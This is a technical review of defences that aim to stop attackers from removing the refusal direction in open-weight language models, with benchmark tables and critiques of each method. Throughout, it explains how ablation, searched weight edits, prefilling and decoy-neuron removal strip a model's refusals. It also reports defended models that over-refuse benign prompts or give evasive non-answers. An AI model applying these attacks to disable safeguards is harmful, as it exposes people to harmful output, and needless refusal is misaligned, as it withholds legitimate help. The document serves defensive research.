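Muhamed and colleagues trained their own LAT models for five other model families and ran only standard ablation on them. Scores for the undefended models are in brackets, and the quality scores are from before the attack.

| Model | ASR under ablation | MT-Bench | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.0 (84.9) | 1.00 (7.92) | 0.4 (98.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 (90.7) | 2.35 (6.78) | 0.0 (94.8) |
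| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 (66.5) | 8.40 (8.35) | 51.2 (80.4) |
| Mistral-7B | 4.2 (86.3) | 7.64 (7.51) | 63.6 (94.0) |
| GLM-4-9B | 59.2 (87.0) | 7.67 (7.78) | 84.4 (96.8) |

The attack success rate is lowest for the models that answer the fewest benign prompts. The Yi model fully answered only one of 250 XSTest prompts and got the lowest possible score on MT-Bench. Its MMLU score stayed at 71.3 after training, however, so the defence would look perfect if judged only by MMLU and the attack success rate.

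The selection procedure probably made the problem worse. Muhamed and colleagues tried perturbation limits of 4, 8 and 12 and kept whichever version best resisted ablation, a rule that favours models that refuse everything.

The LAT versions of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B are the best evidence in LAT's favour. Both still perform well in ordinary conversation and resist standard ablation almost completely, though they refuse many harmless questions. The LAT version of Llama-3-8B also had a good MT-Bench score and a low attack success rate under standard ablation, but the searched edit defeated it. That edit wasn't tested on Gemma or Mistral, so it's hard to know whether they would resist it any better.

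### LAT in the eight-model benchmark

Brugere and colleagues used the published code and default settings for LAT, with a perturbation limit of 6. The table gives harm scores, except in the last column, which gives the share of benign prompts that the LAT model answered.

| Model | Standard edit: undefended | Standard edit: LAT | Affine editing: LAT | Searched edit: LAT | Benign prompts answered |
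|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.452 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.132 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.320 | 0.206 | 0.042 | 0.751 | 0.881 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.121 | 0.299 | 0.011 | 0.351 | 0.587 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.720 | 0.713 | 0.144 | 0.845 | 0.939 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0.109 | 0.862 | 0.919 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.484 | 0.282 | 0.013 | 0.621 | 0.884 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.097 | 0.565 | 0.013 | 0.165 | 0.838 |
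| Qwen3-14B | 0.647 | 0.813 | 0.007 | 0.450 | 0.900 |
| Mean | 0.455 | 0.436 | 0.043 | 0.506 | 0.760 |

On average, LAT makes almost no difference to how well the standard edit works. The small improvement depends on Llama-3.2-1B, which refuses most benign prompts. Without that model, the averages are 0.456 for undefended models and 0.498 for models trained with LAT.

LAT does better against the searched edit, lowering the average from 0.820 to 0.506. Again, part of the gain comes from models that refuse too much. Without Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, the highest harm score under any attack averages 0.81 for the undefended models and 0.74 for the LAT models.

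The low scores under affine editing are puzzling because over-refusal can't explain them. Mistral-7B answers 93.9% of benign prompts and scores 0.713 under the standard edit, but only 0.144 under affine editing, which removes the same direction and adds an offset. On undefended models, the two edits do about equally well.

The size of the offset may matter. Brugere and colleagues used a steering coefficient of −0.5, which in the usual form of the method moves activations past the harmless average by half the gap between the two averages. If harmful requests average 8 along r and harmless ones average 2, every activation ends up at −1. LAT trains a model to refuse while its activations are perturbed, so this constant push might trigger the refusals it was trained to give, or it might just break the output. In either case, an attacker can leave the offset out.

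LAT also makes models nearly immune to prefilling, with an average harm score of 0.003 compared with 0.339 for the undefended models. This is a useful gain against an easy attack, and on Mistral-7B, LAT achieves it without over-refusal, lowering the score from 0.773 to 0.008. But resistance to prefilling is weak evidence of resistance to ablation, which still works well on the same model.

### The limit on the perturbation

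The length limit ε may explain why LAT so often produces either a removable direction or a model that refuses nearly everything. In undefended Llama-3.2-1B, Brugere and colleagues found that the harmful and harmless averages were 0.72 apart in the early layers, 2.37 in the middle and 5.44 in the late ones. A limit of 6 exceeds all three distances, so the search can make a typical harmful request resemble a harmless one. A model that must refuse even then has little information left to distinguish them, and it can easily lower the loss by refusing everything. The trained model refused 86.8% of benign prompts, and only 65.8% of its replies were coherent.

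The same limit can be too small for a model with larger activations. The model can then strengthen its existing refusal signal, which a difference in means will still find. Training against many perturbations therefore doesn't by itself make refusal too spread out for a linear estimate to find. Scaling the limit to each model's activations might reduce the over-refusal, but the objective would still reward a stronger signal along the old direction.

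## Training against the weight edit, and training longer refusals

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and latent adversarial training disturb a model's activations during training, whereas abliteration changes its weights. Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) simulates the weight edit during training and trains the model against the result. Extended-refusal training fine-tunes the model on longer refusals without simulating an attack, in the hope that a refusal spread over several sentences won't depend on one direction.

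### Why safeguards against fine-tuning don't stop ablation

Kuo, Smith and Yadav proposed ART in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, after ablating models protected by two existing safeguards. Both safeguards target harmful fine-tuning. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates a few steps of this retraining, checks whether the retrained copy prefers harmful answers to refusals, and updates the original weights to weaken that preference. SEAM tries to make the retraining backfire. Part of its loss is

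L = cos(∇L_harmful, ∇L_benign)

which is the cosine similarity between the gradients for harmful and for ordinary answers. If training drives it towards −1, a small step that makes harmful answers likelier also makes ordinary answers worse, so an attacker who retrains the model ruins it.

Projecting out a direction takes no gradient steps, so neither loss trains the model to resist it. The model also keeps the harmful knowledge from pretraining, so an attacker only has to stop it from refusing.

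Kuo and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by editing one layer at a time:

W′ = W(I − α r rᵀ)

W is the layer's attention or MLP output matrix, r is the refusal direction at that layer, and α sets the strength. For activations written as rows, this is the usual weight edit applied to a single layer. Suppose earlier layers leave a component of 7 along r and the edited layer normally adds another 7. With α = 1 the layer adds nothing along r, so 7 remains, while α = 2 makes it add −7, which brings the total to zero. A one-layer edit may therefore need α above 1 to do what weight orthogonalization does across the whole network.

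Kuo and colleagues tried the edit at three strengths in each of 32 layers and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if any of the 96 edited models answered it. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The "chosen" edit is the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts.

| Test set | Model | No attack | One random edit | One chosen edit | Any of 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
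| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13 | – | – | 85 |
| | SEAM | 2 | 4 | 58 | 73 |
| | TAR | 5 | 5 | 6 | 26 |
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5 | – | – | 97 |
| | SEAM | 0 | 4 | 84 | 96 |
| | TAR | 4 | 13 | 30 | 68 |
| HarmBench | Undefended | 7 | – | – | 97 |
| | SEAM | 1 | 5 | 8 | 93 |
| | TAR | 29 | 30 | 40 | 77 |

The paper's main table gives lower rates for TAR, 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench. The 33% is hard to believe for 96 edits, because five random edits already reach 52%.

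### Counting a prompt as broken if any edit works

The rates in the last column can't be compared with rates for a single edit. If one edit breaks only the first of two prompts and another breaks only the second, each has a success rate of 50%, but together they break both, for a rate of 100%. The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, independently each time, would count 62% of prompts as broken after 96 tries even if every answer were safe. The 85.3% that Muhamed and colleagues report for ReFAT under the searched weight edit is the highest rate for any single edit over the whole test, so it can't be compared with these figures.

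The any-edit rate is a fair measure of what someone can get by running all 96 models and picking out the useful answers, but it is much less informative about a single uncensored model that somebody might upload.

SEAM fails whether success is counted for one chosen edit or for several together. One chosen edit breaks it on 58% of BeaverTails prompts and 84% of AdvBench prompts. The edit chosen for HarmBench carried over badly, but the best five together reached 90%. For TAR on BeaverTails, nearly all of the attack's measured success comes from counting several edits together, since one chosen edit succeeds on 6% of prompts and the model answers 5% with no attack.

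I would not read much robustness into TAR's 26%, though.

 

TAR's training cut the model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4, while SEAM's cut it to 63.0. The TAR model may therefore give fewer harmful answers simply because it knows less. The rate also depends heavily on the test. Kuo and colleagues report any-edit rates of 83% for TAR, 98% for SEAM and 99% for the undefended model with a different judge and held-out BeaverTails prompts.

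### How ART differs from ReFAT

ART first computes a difference in means at every layer. It edits each layer in turn, measures how much likelier the edit makes the harmful answers in the training data, and keeps the most damaging layer. It repeats this search every ten steps. At each step it computes a loss on the edited model:

L_edit = −log(CE)

CE is the cross-entropy on a harmful answer, which is higher when the model finds the answer less likely. Raising CE from 1 to 2 lowers the loss by 0.69, and lowering it by another 0.69 requires raising CE to 4. The logarithm thus weakens the incentive to raise CE further once a harmful answer is already unlikely. ART applies the gradient of this loss to the unedited weights, together with an ordinary loss that preserves acceptable answers.

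| | ReFAT | ART |
|---|---|---|
| What training alters | Activations on harmful requests | Output matrices of one layer |
| Where | Most layers at once | The layer whose edit does the most damage |
| How often | About half the time | Every step |
| What it refreshes | Directions, every four steps | Choice of layer, every ten steps |
| Goal for the altered model | Give a refusal | Make the harmful answer unlikely |

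ART applies the edited model's gradient to the unedited weights, which is an approximation. If G is the gradient at the edited matrix and r stays fixed, the exact gradient for the original matrix is G(I − α r rᵀ), but ART uses G. With α = 1, the two differ only in the part that changes what the layer writes along r. The edit removes that part, so it has no effect on the edited model. The approximation affects only the edited layer.

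The difference in goals probably matters more. Yu and colleagues train the altered model to imitate a refusal, while ART only penalises the harmful answer, so the edited model can achieve a low loss by changing the subject or writing nonsense. It isn't clear whether ART trains on refusals, because Kuo and colleagues use the same symbol for refusals in one part of the paper and benign text in another. They also say they left out the alignment data used by SEAM and TAR because it made models refuse more benign requests.

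### ART's results in its own paper

Kuo and colleagues trained three versions of Gemma-3-1B for another 200 steps with ART. The first four columns of figures are success rates on BeaverTails in percent, again counting a prompt as broken if any edit works. The last is the percentage of ordinary instructions that the model refused.

| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Any edit | Any edit with prefilling | Benign refusals |
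|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6 | 20 | 93 | 96 | 0.0 |
| with ART | 0 | 5 | 49 | 67 | 11.0 |
| SEAM | 7 | 16 | 80 | 76 | 3.0 |
| with ART | 0 | 2 | 64 | 68 | 9.0 |
| TAR | 5 | 4 | 76 | 66 | 13.5 |
| with ART | 0 | 1 | 55 | 56 | 5.0 |

ART lowers the any-edit rate in all three cases, and it works better alone than when added to SEAM or TAR. An attacker who combines an edit with a compliant opening still succeeds on at least 56% of the prompts. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, cites the remaining rates of 49 to 68% as a limit of the method. The 11% refusal rate is also high for everyday instructions that mostly don't look risky.

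The experiment lacks a model trained with the same penalty on harmful answers but without the simulated edit. ART also made harmful requests less successful with no attack and with prefilling, so some of its effect may come from making harmful text less likely in general.

On Llama-3.1-8B, 1,000 steps of ART lowered the any-edit rate from 99% to 65%. Harmful fine-tuning still worked as well, at 76.8% compared with 76.6% before ART. Adding ART to TAR gave rates of 67% under the edits and 43% under fine-tuning, the best combination in that test.

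### ART in the eight-model benchmark

In the benchmark by Brugere and colleagues, which scores single edits, ART's mean harm is 0.352, compared with 0.499 for the undefended models. Most of the reduction comes under the searched weight edit, where harm falls from 0.820 to 0.371. The table shows the standard weight edit and the highest score under any of the five attacks.

| Model | Standard edit: undefended | Standard edit: ART | Highest: undefended | Highest: ART |
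|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.452 | 0.027 | 0.832 | 0.070 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.320 | 0.383 | 0.806 | 0.421 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.121 | 0.180 | 0.847 | 0.461 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.720 | 0.240 | 0.893 | 0.497 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.160 | 0.847 | 0.598 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.484 | 0.605 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.097 | 0.518 | 0.840 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.647 | 0.831 | 0.928 | 0.831 |

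The highest score averages 0.520 with ART, compared with 0.756 with ReFAT. But ART makes the standard edit work better on the three largest models. The highest score also rises slightly on OLMo-2-13B and falls only from 0.928 to 0.831 on Qwen3-14B.

The benchmark may underrate ART on most of these models. Brugere and colleagues reimplemented the method with LoRA and found that the published learning rate, meant for updating all the weights, was too low for the LoRA matrices. They raised the rate only for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the two models with the lowest harm under the standard edit. On the other six, harm under that edit averages 0.460 with ART and 0.398 without it. A proper test on the larger models would need a learning rate chosen for each one.

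Some of the low harm comes from vague non-answers. The reply that claimed not to know what a user meant by "controversial" came from an ART version of Llama-3.2-1B, and only 67.1% of that model's replies addressed the question. Brugere and colleagues also examined its replies to 500 harmful prompts. A phrase search found a stock refusal in 8. They classed another 163 as evasive by hand, typically because the reply claimed not to understand the request. When they repeated the request or asked the model to go on, none of the 163 conversations produced a harmful answer, and 159 produced the same non-answer word for word. But the model also gives evasive replies to harmless questions. A loss that penalises harmful answers without supplying a refusal could well produce this behaviour.

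Tuning on Qwen2.5-7B shows a similar trade-off. One of the three finalists kept harm at or below 0.033 under all four weight edits, but only 53.5% of its replies were direct. The best finalist raised ART's composite score from 0.607 to 0.730.

ART's protection on Llama-3.2-1B also depends on where the attacker reads the activations. The main tests in both papers use only the last token of the prompt. When Brugere and colleagues let three of the weight edits use any of the last five positions, the highest harm score rose from 0.049 to 0.538. The undefended model's score barely changed, from 0.793 to 0.795. Representation rerouting did worse than ART, with its score rising from 0.135 to 0.776, so its good result on this model also depended on the attacker reading a single position.

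### Refusals that explain themselves

Chat models usually refuse in brief, nearly identical sentences. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction, which makes it easy to ablate. Labunets's later work on the first words of refusals also suggests this.

The group had GPT-4o write refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each response contained a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and fine-tuned three chat models on the mixture, without removing any direction during training.

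To attack each fine-tuned model, they estimated candidate directions at every layer and several token positions, then projected each one out of the output matrices in all layers. They kept the direction that reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. The refusal columns give the percentage of 550 harmful questions that the model refused, so higher is safer.

| Model | Refusals | Refused before edit | Refused after edit | Coherent after edit | MMLU before edit | MMLU after edit |
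|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| | Extended | 100.0 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| | Extended | 100.0 | 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Original | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| | Extended | 100.0 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

These effects are large for such a simple change. The attacker also had more freedom than in ART's own tests, because it searched over token positions and used directions from the defended model.

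The order of the three parts may explain much of the result. A model that opens its refusals with an overview doesn't have to choose whether to refuse by the end of the prompt. The difference in means at that point could reflect the topic more than the decision to refuse, which comes a paragraph later. The edit affects every token, so it would still disable the later refusal if that refusal used the same direction, but apparently it mostly uses others.

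Abu Shairah and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the extended models keep harmful and harmless prompts further apart after the edit. The distance between the two averages fell by 38% in the original Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 13% in the extended version. But separation alone can't explain the difference in refusals, because in Llama-2-7B the edited original has a larger distance than the edited extended model (83.3 versus 61.0) and still refuses fewer of the questions (20.7% versus 92.7%).

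### What the extended-refusal tests leave out

The refusal score comes from a judge that sorts replies into safe and unsafe, so it could count a bland overview as a refusal even if the edit had removed the explicit refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues don't report how many replies declined the request. Some of the replies counted as refusals may also have been incoherent, as 10.9% of the edited Llama-2 model's replies were. The rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 96.7% with the first judge and 89.3% with a second, a gap of 7.4 points, although the researchers report that the two judges differ by at most 4 points.

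The study also has no control model trained on the same prompts with short refusals. Ordinary refusal training can help by itself, as it did for Yu and colleagues on Gemma-7B, though not on Llama-3-8B. The extended refusals probably contribute something, because the gains here are larger and appear in all three models, but how much is unknown. The study doesn't measure over-refusal on benign prompts that look risky either.

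The attack removed one direction at full strength and damaged the extended models more than the originals. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it nearly doubled perplexity from 26.7 to 49.5. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A gentler edit might do better, as the searched weight edit did against ReFAT, but nobody has published that test for extended refusals. Muhamed and colleagues and Brugere and colleagues cite the method but leave it out of their comparisons. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* repeats the original figures without a new experiment.

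An attacker could also estimate the direction from the reply instead of the prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this with reasoning models, which, like the extended-refusal models, write at length before they refuse. In GPT-OSS-20B, a direction taken from the chain of thought cut refusals from 93.4% to 3.5%, while one taken at the end of the prompt cut them to 7.0%. In a distilled Llama-8B model, refusals fell from 38.7% to 0.4% with the chain-of-thought direction and 10.1% with the prompt direction. In two other models, the refusal rates for the two directions were within a percentage point of each other. If extended-refusal training mainly delays the decision to refuse, an attack using a direction estimated just before the explicit refusal might remove the refusal.

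## Defences that spoil the attacker's estimate of the direction

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART teach a model to keep refusing after an attacker removes its refusal direction. Other methods leave refusal largely unchanged and try to make the direction hard to find. An attacker usually estimates the direction with the difference in means, so a defender can make that difference point in an unimportant direction, or shrink it until it has little to do with refusal.

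Moving the refusal direction is not enough to stop ablation. Muhamed and colleagues rotated the outputs of Llama-3-8B's attention and MLP matrices by a fixed angle, and ablation still succeeded 68% of the time. The rotation moves the difference in means along with the refusal direction, so an attacker who estimates the direction on the defended model finds the rotated one. Ablation succeeded more often, 92% of the time, against another of their edits, which added a second signal in fixed proportion to the refusal signal.

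### A decoy at right angles to refusal

Decoy direction optimization (DDO), the defence that Muhamed and colleagues propose, uses a few MLP neurons to write a large extra signal on harmful prompts. Each neuron in Llama-3's MLP layers computes two dot products with its input x, passes one through a gate, and multiplies the results:

output = silu(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x) × w_down

The gate function silu(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. The vector w_down sets the direction in which the neuron writes to the residual stream.

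DDO picks a neuron with an unusually short w_down, which contributes little to the model, and overwrites its weights. It sets w_up to the refusal direction r, w_gate to βr and w_down to su, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to r. If the input has a component a along r, the neuron now writes

s · βa² / (1 + e^(−βa))

units along u. With the settings for Llama-3-8B, β = 1.30 and s = 0.46, that is 2.2 units when a = 2 and 9.5 units when a = 4, but only 0.2 when a = −2. Harmful prompts tend to have a larger a, so they get a much larger decoy. The defence changes one neuron in each of layers 6 to 14.

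The training optimises only the decoy directions u and freezes all the original weights. Its loss has four parts:

- a refusal loss on harmful prompts
- a penalty for changing the model's predictions on harmless prompts
- a confusion loss, which estimates the difference in means on the defended model, ablates it, and penalises any resulting change in the predictions
- a first-word loss, which keeps words like "Sorry" likelier than words like "Sure" at the start of a refusal

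Without the last part, the model could learn to open with "Sure" and then refuse mid-sentence. One run takes about two minutes on an A100 GPU, and the group searched over 30 runs for each model.

Perpendicular decoys alone give little protection. With random choices of u, ablation still succeeded 72.3% of the time on Llama-3-8B, compared with 85.1% on the undefended model. The success rate fell to 1.8% with the full method, but was 43.2% without the confusion loss. Much of DDO's success therefore comes from training against a simulated version of the attack used in the test.

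### The overlap bound

Muhamed and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an attacker's directions can overlap with refusal. Let the columns of a matrix C be differences between harmful and harmless activations, and suppose the attacker removes the k strongest directions in C. Then

overlap ≤ ‖Π_R C‖ / σ_k(C)

Π_R projects onto the refusal directions, ‖·‖ is a matrix's largest singular value, and σ_k(C) is the k-th largest singular value of C. In words, the overlap is at most the size of the refusal signal in the differences, divided by the strength of the weakest direction the attacker removes. An overlap of 0 means the attacker's directions are perpendicular to the refusal directions, and 1 means the two share a direction.

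For a single difference in means, C has one column and the bound is exact. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 7 units along r, and the decoy adds 24 units along u. The difference in means is then (7, 24), which has length 25, so its overlap with r is 7/25 = 0.28. Without the decoy, the overlap would be 1.

A second theorem separates the decoy from everything else in C:

overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ_k(A) − ρ)

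Here σ_k(A) is the strength of the k-th strongest decoy, ρ is the size of the rest of C, and ρ_R is the refusal part of that rest. The bound applies only if σ_k(A) is larger than ρ. In the example, the bound is 7/(24 − 7) = 0.41, while the true value is 0.28. The group doesn't report ρ for a real model, so it isn't clear how tight the bound is in practice.

The theorem also explains why a defender who uses several decoys can't make them all as strong as a single decoy could be. If the squared strengths can add up to at most B², the k-th strongest decoy can have a strength of at most B/√k. With B = 100, the defender can have one decoy of strength 100 or four of strength 50.

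When all the neurons read the same direction r, their decoys rise and fall together and act almost like a single decoy. In the single-neuron version for Llama-3-8B, the strongest decoy measured 158.8 and the second 0.17, so the theorem guarantees essentially no protection against an attacker who removes two directions. In one test, the attack's success rate rose from 4% with one direction removed to 16% with two, 39% with sixteen and 79% with thirty-two, compared with 80% for the undefended model. A separate table gives only 5% with sixteen directions for what looks like the same kind of model, and the group doesn't explain the difference.

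### Why refusal can survive the removal

A small overlap doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse. In the example, (7, 24) is the whole average difference between harmful and harmless prompts at that layer. Removing it there deletes all 7 units of refusal along with the 24 units of decoy.

Refusal can survive ablation if a later layer adds it back. Suppose ablation has already removed the decoy and a later layer adds 7 units along r. Ablating the contaminated direction, which the attacker estimated on the intact model, removes only 7 × 0.28² = 0.55 of those units and leaves 6.45. The linear edit that failed 92% of the time lacked this protection because every attention and MLP output that carried refusal also carried the decoy in the same proportion, so ablating one direction removed both. Muhamed and colleagues attribute DDO's advantage to its nonlinear gate, but keeping the decoy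 separate from later refusal signals may matter just as much.

The placement results fit this account. On Qwen3-8B, ablation succeeded 80% of the time with decoys in the layers that refusal depends on and 35% of the time with decoys in earlier layers. The final, tuned version of the defence lowered the success rate to 8.0%, averaged over the standard tests.

### DDO under stronger attacks

On Llama-3-8B, DDO also did fairly well against the searched weight edit, which succeeded on 18% of requests, compared with 88.7% on the undefended model. The defended model answered 91.6% of benign XSTest prompts, down from 94.8%, and scored 7.38 on MT-Bench, down from 7.89.

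The researchers tested re-estimation on a different version of DDO, with eight groups of neurons that each read a slightly different direction. The 65% below therefore comes from a different model than the 1.8% and 18% rates. A single classifier scored these attacks.

| Round | Attack success rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 6 | 7.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 7.96 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.36 |
| 3 | 28 | 7.09 |
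| 4 | 29 | 6.98 |
| 5 | 65 | 6.17 |
| 6 | 56 | 5.91 |
| 7 | 49 | 6.03 |
| 8 | 53 | 5.82 |

The first round leaves the DDO model's ordinary answers intact but badly damages ReFAT, representation rerouting and RepBend, so DDO's zero is much easier to read as continued refusal. An attacker who wants an MT-Bench score above 7 has a success rate of at most 28% against DDO, compared with 43% against RepBend, 75% against representation rerouting and 73% against the undefended model. The worst-case figure of 65% does not reflect this advantage.

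On five other model families, standard ablation succeeded between 0.0% and 8.0% of the time, and conversation quality barely changed. Muhamed and colleagues didn't try the stronger attacks on those models. The 0.0% result on Mistral-7B also needs careful interpretation. Even without an attack, the share of harmful prompts that drew a stock refusal phrase fell from 58% to 18% after DDO, yet the judges scored only 5.7% of direct harmful requests as answered. Most of the remaining replies were refusals in other words or poor answers, but the published figures don't separate the two.

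An attacker could also look for the altered neurons and disable them. In the single-neuron version, w_gate and w_up are exactly parallel, which should make the neuron easy to spot among thousands of ordinary ones. The group ranked neurons by this similarity, disabled the top ones in each defended layer and then ran ablation, which succeeded at most 17% of the time. This is hard to explain, because disabling the decoy neurons should leave something very close to the original model, on which ablation succeeded 80% of the time. The group may have reused a direction estimated while the decoys were still active, but the description suggests a fresh estimate. Until someone resolves this, the result is weak evidence that attackers can't undo DDO.

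### Aliases and bait

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the refusal signal where a matrix writes it and then repairs the matrices that read it. The method, AMRA, edits each chosen attention or MLP output matrix:

W′ = W + (A − R)ᵀRW

The rows of R are the main directions along which that matrix's outputs differ between harmful and harmless prompts. The rows of A are random vectors called aliases. For example, if R has the single row r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and its alias is (0, 0, 1.6), an output of (1, 8, 1) extends 7 units along r. The edit subtracts 7r = (4.2, 5.6, 0) and adds 7 × (0, 0, 1.6), so the output becomes (−3.2, 2.4, 12.2).

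Later layers were not trained to produce a refusal from (−3.2, 2.4, 12.2). AMRA therefore adjusts every later matrix that reads from the residual stream, fitting a correction on sample prompts so that the matrix produces nearly the same output as before. The correction covers only a few directions, eight in Truong's Llama-3-8B setup. On other inputs, the random aliases can add noise to the model's computation.

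Each edit is linear, like the rotation that failed, so an attacker who estimates the direction again should be able to find an alias. The aliases are also large. With Truong's setting for Llama-3-8B, a typical alias has a length of about 1.6, longer than the unit vector it replaces. AMRA probably protects the model by using different aliases in many layers, so an attacker who removes one direction would remove only part of the signal.

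Truong measured a refusal score after weight orthogonalization, with higher values for stronger refusal. AMRA raised this score from 5.69 to 7.85 on Llama-3-8B and from −16.0 to −1.3 on Gemma-2-9B. Before the attack, the undefended models scored 10.0 and 7.1 respectively. These scores don't measure how often the attacked models answered harmful requests, and the reported attack success rates seem to describe the models before ablation. AMRA lowered GSM8K scores slightly on Llama, from 70.2 to 68.8, and much more on Gemma, from 56.2 to 33.6.

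In Brugere and colleagues' benchmark, AMRA's mean harm score is 0.162, the second lowest of the seven defences, but the lowest scores come from models that can hardly write. The harm columns in the table below show averages over all five attacks.

| Model | Undefended harm | AMRA harm | AMRA coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.283 | 0.007 | 0.186 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.448 | 0.009 | 0.353 |
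| OLMo-2-1B | 0.465 | 0.010 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.504 | 0.063 | 0.538 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.642 | 0.118 | 0.661 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.985 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.734 | 0.541 | 0.998 |

AMRA lowers harm by a modest amount, about 0.2, on the two models that stay coherent. Better settings can help, and the best version from a search over settings on Qwen2.5-7B had harm scores of at most 0.025 under every attack and a coherence of 0.881. The benchmark otherwise used nearly the same settings for every model, whereas Truong tuned them for each one.

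*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) takes a related approach with small trained add-ons that become part of the weights. A bait in one layer distorts the activations that the attacker would measure, and a recovery add-on in the next layer repairs them. The training updates the two separately because the recovery loss would otherwise erase the bait. In tests on four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, a weight edit found by search could lower the refusal rate to 16.25% on average without the defence and to 71.75% with it. These figures cover only edits that barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts, so an attacker who accepts more damage might reduce refusals further. They also count only refusals, not what the other replies contained.

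All of these methods are useless if the original weights are public, so Truong recommends applying AMRA before a model's first release.

### Shrinking the difference

INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues propose, adds no false signal. It trains the model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference in means. Let p be an activation's component along that direction. At each layer, INSEP measures the separability ratio

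(mean p on harmful − mean p on harmless)² / (variance of p on harmful + variance of p on harmless)

If three harmful prompts have components of 5, 7 and 9 and three harmless ones have 1, 2 and 3, the means are 7 and 2 and the variances are 2.67 and 0.67. The ratio of the squared difference in means to the sum of the variances is 25/3.33 = 7.5. Training can lower this ratio by bringing the means together or by spreading out the values within each group. Scaling all the activations down doesn't help, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor.

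The model could also satisfy this loss by losing the ability to recognise harmful requests. INSEP guards against that with three further terms:

L = 4 · d/d₀ + 4 · R + 2 · C + 2 · P

The first term is the highest separability ratio d of any layer, divided by its starting value d₀. R is the loss on the original model's own refusals of harmful prompts, and C is the loss on its own answers to harmless ones. P trains the model to refuse after a supplied compliant opening. INSEP drops the original model's mistakes from this data, so it doesn't train on harmful answers or needless refusals.

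At each step, the algorithm draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and keeps the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart. It recomputes the difference in means on these prompts and updates a LoRA adapter. Unlike ReFAT and ART, it never removes a direction during training.

In the benchmark, INSEP's mean harm score is 0.083, the lowest of the seven defences, compared with 0.499 for undefended models. Each model's highest score under the five attacks averages 0.148 across the eight models with INSEP, compared with 0.820 with no defence, 0.756 with ReFAT and 0.520 with ART. Mistral-7B does worst with INSEP, with a highest score of 0.373. The INSEP models write coherently and answer 89.5% of benign prompts on average, compared with 93.9% for the originals. Phi-4 accounts for much of the difference, falling from 89.7% to 78.3%.

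A test on Qwen2.5-7B shows how much of the defence's effect comes from reducing separability. The middle row gives the results of training with only the three behavioural terms and randomly chosen prompts.

| Training | Standard edit | Self-organising map | Searched edit | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.101 |
| Behavioural terms only | 0.430 | 0.448 | 0.381 | 0.009 |
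| Full INSEP | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.022 |

Training a model on its own refusals and answers, with supplied openings mixed in, roughly halves the harm under the standard and searched edits, but makes the self-organising-map attack more effective. Reducing separability accounts for the rest of the improvement and reverses the increase in that attack's effectiveness. This comparison is good evidence that reducing separability, INSEP's central idea, improves the defence beyond what the training achieves alone. There is no similar evidence for ReFAT because this benchmark has no matching control for it.

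### Separating prompts is not causing refusal

Brugere and colleagues tested whether harmful and harmless prompts had become harder to tell apart in Llama-3.2-1B. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 at chance. Along the estimated refusal direction at layer 8, AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.488.

Another direction still separated the prompts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. The researchers computed it by multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. This whitened direction favours dimensions in which activations vary little, because even a small gap between the classes can separate them there. For example, if the class means differ by 0.3 along an axis with a standard deviation of 3, and by 0.1 along another with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference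 in means points mostly along the first axis, where the classes overlap almost completely, while the whitened direction points along the second, where the means are ten standard deviations apart.

An attacker might expect that direction to be the better one to remove. The researchers tried both on the undefended and defended models.

| Model | Direction removed | AUC | Harm after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
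| Undefended | Difference in means | 0.997 | 0.540 |
| Undefended | Whitened | 1.000 | 0.395 |
| INSEP | Difference in means | 0.488 | 0.032 |
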